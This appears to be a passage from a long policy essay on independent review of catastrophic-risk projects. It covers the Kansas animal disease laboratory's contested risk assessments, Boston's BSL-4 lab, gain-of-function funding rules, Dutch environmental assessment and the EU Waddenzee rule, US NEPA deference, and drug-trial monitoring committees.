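The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility is meant to replace a laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island, where government scientists have studied foreign animal diseases since 1954. They most fear foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads very fast among cattle and pigs. The United States has been free of it since 1929, and federal law has kept research on the live virus off the mainland since 1937. The new laboratory would be the first in the country to hold large livestock at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, used for dangerous diseases with no treatment.

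In January 2009 the department chose Manhattan, Kansas, from six possible sites. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that the department had used a poor model of how the virus would spread through the air and had left out the effect of an outbreak on the domestic market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility*, a 2008 law had already required the Department of Agriculture to issue the permit that the laboratory needed to hold the virus.

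An outbreak would be an economic disaster but would not kill large numbers of people, so most statutes would not define it as a catastrophic risk. The same procedure would work for a worse hazard.

### How Congress withheld the money

The condition was section 560 of the department's appropriations act for 2010, which the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, reprinted in its evaluation. The steps were these:

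1. Within 90 days of the act, the department had to sign a contract with the Academy for an evaluation.
2. The department had to assess the risk at the Kansas site, including how far the virus would travel after a spill, how it would spread among nearby animals and what that would cost.
3. The Academy had four months from the end of that assessment to evaluate it.
4. The department had to send both the assessment and the evaluation to the appropriations committees of the House and Senate.
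5. With the Department of Agriculture, it also had to send them a report on how officials would issue the virus permit, with plans for an emergency response.
6. Thirty days after the later of these two submissions, the department could commit the money to construction.

The act did not require a favourable evaluation. The department had to wait for the reviewers to report, but could then build unless Congress passed another law. The thirty days gave Congress a little time to do so.

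The department paid for the review, but Congress had named the reviewer, so the department could not choose a lenient one. The committee was to judge only the "adequacy and validity" of the assessment, not to evaluate the safety of the laboratory itself or comment on the choice of Kansas.

The reviewers started early enough to change what the department studied. The department sent them its draft work plan with 28 questions. It had intended to study little except the airborne spread of foot-and-mouth virus. The committee told it to consider other diseases and other ways a pathogen could leave the building, such as in waste water or on *fomites*, the boots, clothes and tools that can carry a virus. The department accepted the changes before its contractors did the work.

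### Nearly 70% over fifty years

The department delivered its assessment in June 2010. The assessment concluded that the laboratory brought "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of the virus arriving in the country some other way. It did not estimate that other chance, so it had nothing to compare the laboratory's risk with.

They had also estimated the risk from each escape route separately, without calculating the total over the laboratory's expected life of fifty years. The committee calculated that total from the department's own figures. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) reports a nearly 70% chance over the fifty years that an escape would infect animals outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

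A risk that looks tolerable for one year can grow to this size quite easily. If p is the chance of an escape in any year, and it stays the same, the chance of at least one escape in fifty years is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This reaches 70% when p is about 0.024, or 1 in 42 a year.

The committee did not endorse the 70% figure. In its closing chapter, *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, it said the true risk could well be higher because the risk assessment had omitted important routes. These included the daily washing of large animal pens, which throws a lot of material into the air, and the veterinary clinics next door, which treat many sick animals. The risk assessment also assumed that officials could find and cull between 120 and 720 infected herds a day, which the committee did not believe. The committee was also seriously worried that the designers had left out backup air filters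 to save money. It could not check the results of the epidemic model because it could not find out what inputs had been used.

The committee agreed with much of the assessment, including its finding that human error was the most likely cause of an escape. It also agreed that the country needed such a laboratory. But it judged the assessment "not entirely adequate or valid".

### The second condition was weaker

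Under the 2010 act, this verdict had no legal effect of its own. Congress gave it legal effect in 2011 through section 1647 of that year's spending law, which the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) also reprints. The department could not spend that year's construction money until it had finished half of the design and sent Congress a revised assessment. The revision had to address the shortcomings the Academy had found, describe how to reduce the risks significantly, and give the overall risk for the full fifty years.

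The new law again required the Academy to evaluate the department's revision within four months. The committee's summary says the funds were frozen until this second review was complete, but the text of the law froze them only until the department submitted its revision. The funds could therefore be released without anyone outside the department agreeing that the revision addressed the shortcomings.

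A spending condition needs no plaintiff with standing and no injunction, and it applies before construction begins, when changes cost little. But the condition in each law covered only the money in that act, and a single sentence in the 2011 law exempted the new funds from the 2010 condition. A permanent statute would be harder to weaken.

### From 70% to 0.11%

The department delivered its revised assessment in February 2012. The assessment covered 142 ways the virus might escape, and its estimate of the total risk was hundreds of times lower than the previous one.

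| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Design work complete | 15% | 65% |
| Chance of an escape over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely causes | Fomites, and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Reviewers' verdict | "not entirely adequate or valid" | "technically inadequate in critical respects" |

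The National Research Council called the new document a substantial improvement, with better methods and clearer explanations. It accepted that a better building might explain some of the fall in estimated risk, but attributed much of the rest to the assumptions.

Respirators were the most important of these. In the 2010 assessment, about half of the 70% came from workers who breathed in the virus without wearing a respirator and carried it outside. The 2012 assessment assumed that everyone handling infected animals would always wear one. The committee suspected that this rule was added because of the earlier result. The 2012 assessment also assumed that respirators would fail 2.5% of the time, but the study it cited reported a failure rate of about 75%.

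Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere had considered respirators and decided they were unnecessary, and newer experiments with a couple of strains suggested that showering and changing clothes was enough. If that holds for other strains, the 2010 assessment exaggerated the risk from this route, and the 2012 assessment then relied on a doubtful mask to remove a risk that was already small. So the 70% figure was probably not reliable either.

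Other assumptions all pushed the same way. The National Research Council found that the authors had assumed at least a hundred times too little virus in some kinds of spill. They expected the laboratory's staff to make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere, with little justification. They treated each system as working perfectly or not at all, though a filter can be half broken without setting off an alarm. Because the model multiplied these numbers together, modest optimism in each had a large effect. Three factors that are each ten times too low make the answer a thousand times too low:

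10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻³

The authors also treated all failures as independent, which is the mistake of the engineer who forgets that two pumps share a power supply.

Their estimates for natural disasters, by contrast, were too high. They had used the wrong kind of ground movement for a low building, which made a damaging earthquake look perhaps twenty times more likely than it was, and had ignored the strength of the planned structure. They found natural disasters about twenty times more likely to release the virus than failures in daily operation. Their total therefore implies a risk from daily operation of roughly one in a million a year, although the virus had escaped from a British laboratory as recently as 2007.

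The committee concluded that the document was "an insufficient basis on which to judge the risks". It gave no estimate of its own because that was outside its task. Congress therefore had two estimates, 70% and 0.11%, and good reasons to distrust both. This is a drawback of Arvidsson's rule that the reviewer should not estimate the risk. After months studying the inputs, the committee could surely have said whether the risk was closer to one in ten or one in a thousand, which would have been useful to legislators.

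### What the department did next

The committee's chair, Greg Baecher, said at a press conference that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political or policy decision, according to the Kansas City radio station KCUR. Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012) reports that on the day the evaluation came out, Kansas's two senators and its governor issued a joint statement urging construction.

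The Department of Homeland Security announced that its revised assessment satisfied Congress's requirements. It said it would deal with the committee's questions later, as part of an "iterative" process. It also asked the National Research Council to review whether the country needed such a laboratory, but ruled out any discussion of sites other than Kansas.

The review changed the design. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* found that the 65% plans dealt with the design problems raised in 2010. The 2010 committee had complained that the exhaust air system lacked backup filters, and the department now described the system as fully redundant. Some of these changes might have happened anyway as the design matured, but they closely match the committee's complaints. The review did not change the location, which the committee was never allowed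 to try to change.

The committee had warned readers not to take its comments on the plans as an evaluation of the facility's safety. Even so, the Department of Homeland Security's *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility*, a 2016 web page, cites the Council in support of the design and adds that the designers had adopted every recommendation from earlier risk assessments. USDA's *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* says the 2012 review found that the design would "meet or exceed" modern standards. Neither page mentions that the same reviewers had found the risk assessment inadequate. A review law could require anyone who cites a favourable finding to publish the review's main conclusion beside it.

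### The gate that is still shut

Construction of the laboratory building began in 2015 and cost $1.25 billion. The department reported construction complete in May 2022 and handed the building to the Department of Agriculture in February 2024. In July 2026 the laboratory still could not do the work it was built for.

The obstacle is an ordinary licensing rule that bars anyone in the United States from holding a *select agent*, one of a listed group of dangerous pathogens and toxins, without registering with the Federal Select Agent Program. Before the programme registers a laboratory, inspectors want a report showing that every safety system has been tested and works. The report Homeland Security supplied was not good enough. An outside firm hired by the Department of Agriculture found no major fault in the design, but it counted 5 failures, 117 inconclusive items and 57 missing items in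 the testing records.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) lists 16 problems serious enough to fail an inspection, including faults in room seals, air supply and air pressure. The department expected to register the level 3 areas, where scientists would work on foot-and-mouth disease, in spring 2027, but had no date for the level 4 areas. By April 2026, the extra work and running the unused laboratories had cost about $76 million.

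Two expert committees had argued over probabilities that nobody could verify. The inspectors check whether the doors seal, and the laboratory must wait until they do. This power to hold up the laboratory makes registration a stronger check than the Academy's evaluation, but registration covers less, since inspectors have no say over whether the laboratory should be in cattle country. Registration also isn't wholly independent, because the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, runs the programme jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and will also help to run the laboratory.

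### Boston: the building came first

In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, agreed to pay for most of a level 4 laboratory at Boston University's medical campus. The site is in the South End, close to some of the city's most crowded neighbourhoods. Massachusetts law required an environmental impact report, and the state's environment secretary approved the report in 2004.

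Ten residents sued. Their best point was that the university's worst case was an escape of anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, although the laboratory would handle diseases that do. In 2006 a state judge set the approval aside, but construction continued. The same year residents also sued the NIH in federal court under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that the collider's opponents had tried to use in Hawaii.

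The NIH then drafted a further risk assessment, which compared Boston with a suburban and a rural site and found the city no more dangerous. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council whether the draft's analyses were "sound and credible", whether the NIH had identified representative worst cases, and whether the comparison established which site, if any, was riskier. In November 2007 the Council's committee answered that the draft was not sound and credible, had not developed the worst cases properly, and contained too little information to compare the sites. The committee added that its criticisms applied to the document and did not mean the laboratory was dangerous.

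Two weeks later the state's highest court ruled for the residents in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007). It held that the secretary had acted arbitrarily in approving a report that did not consider the release of a contagious disease or whether a less crowded site would reduce the harm. The court did not decide whether the laboratory was safe. The ruling fits Johnson's view of what courts can do, since a judge doesn't need to understand virology to see that anthrax is the wrong test. It helped that, unlike the collider's opponents, the residents lived near the building and had a state law that required a report whose gaps a judge could identify.

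The NIH started again and appointed a new advisory panel in 2008. The National Research Council's committee commented on the new assessment in stages as the contractors wrote it. The final 2012 version covered thirteen pathogens and the same three kinds of site. The NIH and the state approved the laboratory in 2013. Later that year, the federal judge ruled for the NIH, since American courts usually defer to an agency that has studied a problem thoroughly. The city's health commission gave the last permission for level 4 work in December 2017, and the work began in 2018.

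The university had finished the building in 2008, so its most secure rooms stood unused for ten years. The review produced a far better assessment and kept dangerous pathogens out until that assessment was finished. The site stayed the same, as Justice Douglas might have predicted from his dissent about Fermi 1. Once the building stood in the South End, finding the rural site safer would have meant abandoning it. The Kansas condition was less strict on paper, but it came while the designers could still add filters.

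### Conditions on dangerous research

An experiment can be dangerous even in a safe building. In *gain-of-function* research, scientists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Defenders say the research helps health officials recognise dangerous strains early.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily. The pause first affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue. The government commissioned an outside study of the risks and benefits and asked a federal advisory board on biosecurity for recommendations. The pause would end only when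 the government adopted a new policy, so scientists could do nothing themselves to end it sooner.

Under the 2017 policy, a funding agency that wanted to support work likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen" had to send the proposal to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services. The panel asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question more safely. It reviewed projects before agencies funded them, which is the right time. But its members were federal officials whose names the department did not publish, and the department also included the NIH, the main funder.

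By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Perhaps few proposals met the definition, which covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. But the funding agency decided which projects to refer, so outsiders could not tell whether it referred so few because the research was safe or because it read the rule narrowly. The rules for small nuclear launches have the same weakness.

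In May 2024 the White House replaced this framework with a broader one. Researchers would have to check their own proposals against a longer list of pathogens and outcomes, their institutions would review the answers, and the riskiest projects would still go to a federal department. The institutional review gave someone other than the funder a chance to raise concerns, though a university that wants the grant is not an independent reviewer.

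The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

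The NIH had to apply the order before anyone had written the policy. It asked grant holders to identify affected work by the end of June 2025, and in July it suspended dozens of studies. The 120-day deadline passed in early September without a replacement policy. During those months, scientists with suspended projects had neither settled criteria to meet nor an outside reviewer to persuade. The pause was much stronger than anything the Academy's committees could bring about in Kansas or Boston, but it applied to a category of research and did not require anyone to find a fault in a particular safety assessment.

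All of these rules worked mainly through federal funding. A company or foundation that paid for its own experiments could avoid them unless another legal requirement, such as select agent registration, applied. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to propose a way to cover privately funded work, and acknowledged that this might need new legislation.

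## Environmental assessment: a standing review commission and a strict rule on doubt

Environmental law reaches further than the funding rules on dangerous research, because a company that pays for its own mine or airport still needs a permit. As van der Zee (2023), in *Strengthening Environmental Decision Making through Legislation*, notes, more than a hundred countries provide for environmental assessment, in which someone studies the damage a project might do before an authority approves it. The developer or a hired consultant often writes the report, so lawmakers have had decades to decide who should check it. Their answers differ widely:

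| | Dutch review commission | EU Habitats Directive | US National Environmental Policy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the assessment | A panel of outside experts | The authority that issues the permit, then the courts | The courts, if somebody sues |
| What they ask | Is the information good enough for a decision? | Is it certain that the protected site will not suffer? | Did the agency examine the effects reasonably? |
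| What follows if the answer is no | Advice to repair the report, which the authority may ignore | Refusal, unless an exception applies | The agency may have to redo the report |

### How the Dutch commission works

A law established the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA; in Dutch, the Commissie mer) in 1987 (NCEA, 2025). The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 2024, now defines its role. The developer writes the assessment, and a public authority, such as a town council or a minister, decides whether to approve the project. The commission tells the authority whether the assessment contains all the information needed to give the environment full weight in the decision. It expresses no view on whether the project is a good idea.

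The commission forms a new panel for each case. According to NCEA, each panel has a chair, a technical secretary and several specialists, whom the commission picks from a pool of several hundred. It can therefore choose a bat ecologist for a wind farm or a noise engineer for an airport, whereas the American reactor committee judges every design with the same small group.

A factsheet from Commissie mer (2025) sets out the procedure:

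1. Before the research starts, the authority can ask the commission what the assessment should cover.
2. When the developer has finished the assessment, a panel with as many of the same members as possible reads it and visits the site.
3. The panel sends the authority a draft opinion and discusses it with the authority and the developer.
4. The commission publishes its opinion, usually within about six weeks.
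5. If essential information is missing, the authority can ask the commission to hold back its final opinion while the developer fills the gaps. The commission publishes a provisional opinion in the meantime, and issues the final one if the developer misses the agreed date.

Publishing the provisional opinion stops an authority from burying bad news by promising a repair that never comes.

The law requires this review only for plans and programmes, such as a city's heating strategy. For individual projects it is voluntary. Until 2024 the law required it for complex projects such as roads and dike reinforcement, but Commissie mer's *Rondetafelgesprek over de Omgevingswet* explains that the new Act ended this duty. Authorities still request reviews quite often, and 101 of the 155 opinions issued in 2024 were voluntary, according to Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026). Nobody knows how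 many project assessments go unreviewed. The infrastructure ministry, IenW (2026), was still exploring whether a search of public records could produce a count.

One argument for concentrating review on plans is that an authority can change a plan at less cost than a half-built road. But catastrophic risk usually lies in the details of a single project, and a proponent with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer for review.

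### How independent is it?

The commission chooses its own panels. It charges fees on a published scale and starts work only after it is paid, so the payment can't depend on the result. The fee may still discourage authorities from asking for its opinion. They have had to pay since mid-2014, and the number of opinions fell by about a quarter in 2015. NCEA's *Annual report 2015* attributes the decline to the fees and to changes in the law that made review compulsory in fewer cases. Members of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, later cited an evaluation that found some municipalities avoided environmental assessment altogether, partly because they thought the commission's advice too expensive. A law could remove that temptation by making the review compulsory or funding it from general taxation.

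The meeting about the draft is another weak point. In March 2025 a Dutch newspaper reported that Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, and the infrastructure ministry had got the commission to soften an opinion by changing "incorrect" and "wrongly" to "partly inconsistent" and "debatable". The minister denied any pressure in written answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025). He said that both parties had commented on the draft in the usual way, and that the commission had then changed some wording on its own authority without changing the thrust of its advice.

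He may be right, though his ministry was among those accused. Letting a proponent correct factual mistakes makes a review more accurate. But a member of parliament who reads "debatable" will worry less than one who reads "incorrect". If the commission always published its drafts and the comments on them, readers could judge why the wording had changed.

### Nine assessments in ten fall short

In 2025 the commission reviewed 68 assessments and found that 62 of them, or 91%, lacked information. Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) lists nature, water, noise, health and landscape as the usual gaps. The commission also reviewed 17 assessments that developers had revised after an earlier review, and found only three good enough. The year before, eight of 25 had passed. A second review is voluntary, so these figures don't show how many gaps developers filled in assessments that weren't reviewed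 again.

Such a high failure rate probably reflects both poor assessments and a demanding commission. Whatever the cause, it poses a problem for Arvidsson's test of reasonable doubt about an assessment's reliability. If every missing piece of information counted as reasonable doubt, the Netherlands would have paused nine plans in ten. The reviewer needs to separate gaps that could change the decision from those that only make the report worse.

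The government wanted to let the Borssele nuclear plant run beyond 2033, the closing date in the law. In its 2024 advice, the commission identified a serious gap: engineers had not finished studying whether the plant could safely run longer, so nobody could yet justify a new date.

### What happens after a bad review

On 15 May 2026 the commission published its opinion on new rules for flights at Schiphol. The minister of infrastructure had commissioned the environmental assessment and would also decide on the rules, so he was both proponent and authority. The commission's press release, *Milieueffectrapport Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol onduidelijk en niet compleet* (Commissie mer, 2026), advised him to revise the assessment before deciding.

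One of its main complaints was that the assessment mostly compared the new rules with an imaginary future in which the government kept tolerating breaches of the airport's noise rules, as it had for years, and the airport had more flights than it actually did. This made the harm look smaller. The assessment also left out some obvious alternatives. Commissie mer's *Technische briefing TK Commissie IenW Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol 2026* (2026) mentions closing the airport for all or part of the night. Van der Zee explains that such choices matter because people tend to form opinions from whatever information they are given, even when they know it is one-sided, and one-sided information makes them more confident.

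The minister replied the same day. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Advies Commissie voor de mer over MER LVB Schiphol* (2026), he promised to follow the advice as far as practicable, but he still wanted to adopt the rules quickly because a court had ordered the state in March 2024 to restore residents' legal protection within a year. That deadline had passed. New noise limits would need a separate international procedure lasting several years. He also argued that whether the rules protected residents well enough was a political question, which environmental research alone could not answer.

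The commission had no power to make him wait, but parliament did. MRS (2026), an advisory council on Schiphol, records that the senate had postponed its debate on the draft rules until the commission reported. A purely advisory review can therefore cause a pause if a body with power chooses to wait for it.

The six weeks may not last, because the European Commission has proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments. Commissie mer's *Position paper milieuomnibus* (2026) warns that the regulation's deadlines would probably make the Dutch commission's advice impossible, and that hurried assessments would cause delays later, when courts rejected them.

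### The Waddenzee rule

The EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of nature sites called Natura 2000. It sets a rule for what authorities must do when they are unsure, but does not create a review commission. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), known as *Waddenzee*.

In 1999 and 2000 the Dutch government licensed boats to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea, a shallow stretch of coast where millions of birds feed. Two conservation groups objected that dredging damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most available studies did not clearly show significant harm. Dutch policy gave nature the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt was "obvious", so the boats could fish.

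The Court set a much stricter test. An authority must order an assessment if it cannot rule out a significant effect on the site from objective information. It may then approve the project only if it is certain that the project will not harm the site's integrity, meaning that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains". The fishermen therefore needed evidence that their fishing was safe, and could no longer rely on the lack of proof that it caused harm. The Netherlands ended mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea from 2005.

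The Court based this on the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should not wait for proof of harm before preventing it. The *Waddenzee* rule turns that general principle into instructions an official can follow, by specifying who must produce the evidence, how good it must be, and what happens without it. The words "objective information" also exclude pure speculation, much as an entry condition would in a law on dangerous experiments.

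In practice this standard overlaps with Arvidsson's, because an authority can hardly be certain that a site is safe based on a report it does not trust.

### What the rule did to Dutch building

Nitrogen compounds from manure and exhaust fumes settle on heaths and bogs and fertilise them, so grasses crowd out rarer plants. Many protected Dutch sites already receive more nitrogen than they can absorb. In 2015 the government adopted a programme under which it predicted the benefits of cleaner barns and habitat restoration, and let new projects use part of the expected improvement before it happened.

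In November 2018 the European Court ruled that a country could use such a programme in principle, but could not count future benefits that were still uncertain when it approved a project. In May 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, struck the programme down. Permits for farms, roads and houses stopped. Press reports commonly estimate that roughly 18,000 projects were delayed or in doubt, though many of them were not cancelled.

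The rule against counting uncertain benefits would be useful in other fields. The 2012 assessment of the Kansas animal laboratory cut its risk estimate partly by assuming that staff would always wear respirators. Under the European Court's approach, the assessment would have had to show that the respirators worked before counting their benefit.

Dutch governments then spent years looking for ways around the problem. They lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways in 2020, which reduced emissions a little. In 2021 they exempted the building phase of projects from nitrogen permits, but the Council of State rejected the exemption in November 2022, in a case about Porthos, a scheme to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea. In December 2024 the Council restricted businesses' use of another shortcut, which was to avoid a new permit by offsetting new emissions against old ones on the same site.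 A month later, in a case brought by Greenpeace, a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half of the vulnerable area below its critical nitrogen level by the end of 2030.

In June 2026 the cabinet agreed on a €20 billion plan to cut nitrogen pollution (Pascoe, 2026, *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels*). Farmers must cut ammonia emissions by 42% to 46% between 2019 and 2035, and there will be restricted zones around vulnerable sites. The cabinet presented the bill in November. *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that builders welcomed it, farmers still had fundamental objections, and Greenpeace accused the cabinet of ignoring the 2025 judgment. The cabinet has no majority, so it needs opposition votes to pass the bill.

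The plan also foresees a higher threshold for permits from 2027. The present one is 0.005 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year. A mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams, so this comes to

0.005 × 14 g = 0.07 g

or about three grains of rice spread over a hectare. A raised bog, among the most sensitive habitats, can absorb roughly 500 moles a year, which is 100,000 times as much. No ecologist could detect the effect of one project at the threshold. But if a bog is already overloaded, nobody can show that a little more is harmless either, and thousands of small additions make a large one.

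### The exception for overriding public interest

The Directive lets a government approve a harmful project if there is no alternative and "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" require it. These reasons can be social or economic. The government must compensate for the damage, usually by protecting or creating habitat elsewhere, and tell the European Commission what it has done. Rotterdam extended its port into the sea under this exception, and the state protected an area of seabed as compensation.

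For sites with the rarest habitats or species, the acceptable reasons are narrower. A government may rely on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, but must ask for the European Commission's opinion before relying on any other reason.

This separates two decisions that other systems tend to mix. Scientific evidence determines whether the site is safe. If the site is not safe, a government can still go ahead, but it has to admit the harm and defend its choice. The builder of an ordinary housing estate could rarely use this exception, because it requires proof that no other location would do.

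### The American "hard look"

The collider's opponents in Hawaii relied on the National Environmental Policy Act. Under the Act, the agency responsible for the environmental report is sometimes also the project's proponent or main funder, as in the Boston laboratory suits. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) describes the Act as purely procedural. An agency that honestly reports severe damage may still go ahead with the project.

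No permanent body reviews the assessments, so judges test them. They traditionally ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, meaning it gathered the relevant facts, considered alternatives and explained its reasoning. This is a kind of reliability review, but it happens only if someone with legal standing sues. There has always been disagreement about how hard judges should press the agency.

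In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court told lower courts to scrutinize environmental assessments less closely. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved a group of Utah counties' application to build it after an assessment of more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court overturned the approval because the Board had not properly examined the extra oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none.

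Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, reasoned that agencies are better than courts at the expert judgement and prediction needed to decide how deeply to study each effect. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes him summing up the judge's role in one word, "Deference". The Act also requires agencies to study the effects of the "proposed action", and ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) records the Court's view that the drilling and refining were separate projects. Kavanaugh also complained that demanding judges had driven agencies to write ever longer reports, which delayed projects and stopped some altogether. WilmerHale quotes his description of the Act as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

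Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. They thought earlier cases had already settled the matter by holding that an agency need not study harms it has no power to prevent. The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much the majority changed.

The argument for deference was strong in this case because the Board had no stake in the railway and had studied it at great length. The argument is much weaker when an agency assesses its own experiment, since the agency has the same motive to be optimistic as any other proponent, but the majority did not distinguish between the two situations. The limit on separate projects would matter less for a collider or a pathogen laboratory, where the feared disaster comes from the project itself.

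Another part of the ruling matters more for irreversible risks. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court may find an assessment inadequate and still leave the approval in force while the agency corrects it. That is sensible for a railway, which takes years to build and which its owners can reroute or close, but an experiment that could cause a catastrophe on its first day might do so before the agency has corrected the assessment.

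### Would the strict rule suit a catastrophic risk?

The *Waddenzee* rule let conservation groups stop a project without proving that it would do harm, which American litigants cannot do. Ministers could not use optimistic forecasts to defeat these challenges. The rule also forced successive governments to deal with a problem they would have preferred to postpone.

The rule did less for nature itself. Dutch ammonia emissions have fallen by 18% since 2019, but Pascoe judges that efforts to cut pollution have largely failed. One reason is that the rule applies most directly to new permits, while most of the nitrogen comes from existing farms and roads. A campaign group has asked courts to withdraw the permits of around 130 farms, and Darroch's *Courts asked to shut 130 farms for breaching nitrogen limits* (2026) reports that provincial governments had refused to do so. A court annulled Schiphol's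 nature permit in June 2025, but the government has continued to tolerate flights without one. Outside the Netherlands, EEB's *Implementation of rulings for nature conservation* (2020) found that some harmful activities continued after the European Court had ruled against them.

So people waiting for a new house bore much of the burden of pollution that others had caused. This unfairness would be smaller for a new kind of experiment, because there is no long-established industry to protect and the law can apply before any experiment starts.

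It is harder to say whether a risk that is never zero could pass. The rule does not demand absolute certainty, which Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court in *Waddenzee*, wrote is almost impossible to attain. A project can satisfy the rule, as Porthos did. Nine months after rejecting the general exemption, the Council of State let Porthos proceed because the project's own assessment had shown that its small, temporary emissions would not harm the protected sites.

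Porthos could pass because ecologists could study particular plants in particular places. A reactor's designers can show that a meltdown is very unlikely, but not that it will never happen. Read literally, the rule would forbid every reactor and every laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. A law on catastrophic risk would therefore need to set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, such as one in a million per year, and require that no reasonable scientific doubt remain that the project is below it. The limit would also need to be high enough for a safety argument to reliably show that a project meets it.

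A limit for each project would not be enough if there were many projects. If a hundred laboratories each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous escape every year, the chance of at least one such escape would be about 1 in 100 a year. The Habitats Directive deals with this by requiring authorities to consider each project "in combination with other plans or projects", and a catastrophic-risk law could copy those words.

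A law would also have to specify whose doubt counts. The Court refers to the best scientific knowledge in the field. That standard works well in ecology because many ecologists have no stake in a particular cockle bed. If it had applied to the LHC in 2008, the authority would have had to go back to particle physicists, nearly all of whom wanted the collider to run.

The public-interest exception would also need changing. Compensation could not justify going ahead, because protecting habitat elsewhere would not make up for a pandemic. The narrower exception for the rarest habitats is a better model. If only human health or public safety could override the doubt, a government could still approve urgent work on a vaccine, but not a dangerous experiment for the sake of jobs or prestige.

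## Drug trials: monitoring committees, clinical holds and advisory votes

Reviewers of a proposed mine or airport have to judge a prediction. In a drug trial, reviewers can also follow the results as they come in and stop the trial before many people are hurt. American drug trials can face three separate checks. A committee of outside experts follows the results of a large trial, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block or halt a trial, and a panel of advisers may vote in public before the FDA approves a drug.

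### The only people who see the results

A *data monitoring committee* reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and advises the *sponsor*, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The committee usually has three to nine members, mostly doctors, with a statistician or two and an ethicist, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), University of Washington course notes for statisticians. The idea goes back to 1967, when advisers to the NIH recognised that people running a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. Federal rules require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

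The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the monitoring committee's members, and the sponsor pays them. To limit the sponsor's influence, the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), still listed as a draft in July 2026, advises that members have no other financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and warns against choosing people with strong views on the treatment. It also notes that too rigid a rule would exclude the researchers who know most. This difficulty was greater in the collider dispute, because particle physics has far fewer qualified outsiders than medicine.

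In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug, but the monitoring committee knows or can find out. An independent statistician compares the groups and presents the results in a closed session, which the sponsor is not allowed to attend. A sponsor that saw its drug doing worse than the comparison might change what the trial measured, and doctors who heard that it was doing better might stop enrolling patients, who could be assigned to the comparison group. A monitoring committee therefore knows more about the results than the sponsor does, whereas the Kansas laboratory's reviewers could not even find out what had gone into the epidemic model.

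Before the trial starts, or at least before anyone looks at the results, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter. It sets out when the committee meets, who may attend, which analyses it receives and what results would justify stopping early, so nobody can change the stopping criteria after seeing the data. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change, suspend enrolment or stop. The sponsor makes the final decision, but sponsors almost always accept the advice, according to the University of Washington notes.

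### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a drug does nothing. The two groups will still differ a little by luck. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so a single look at a useless drug gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Every further look gives luck another chance:

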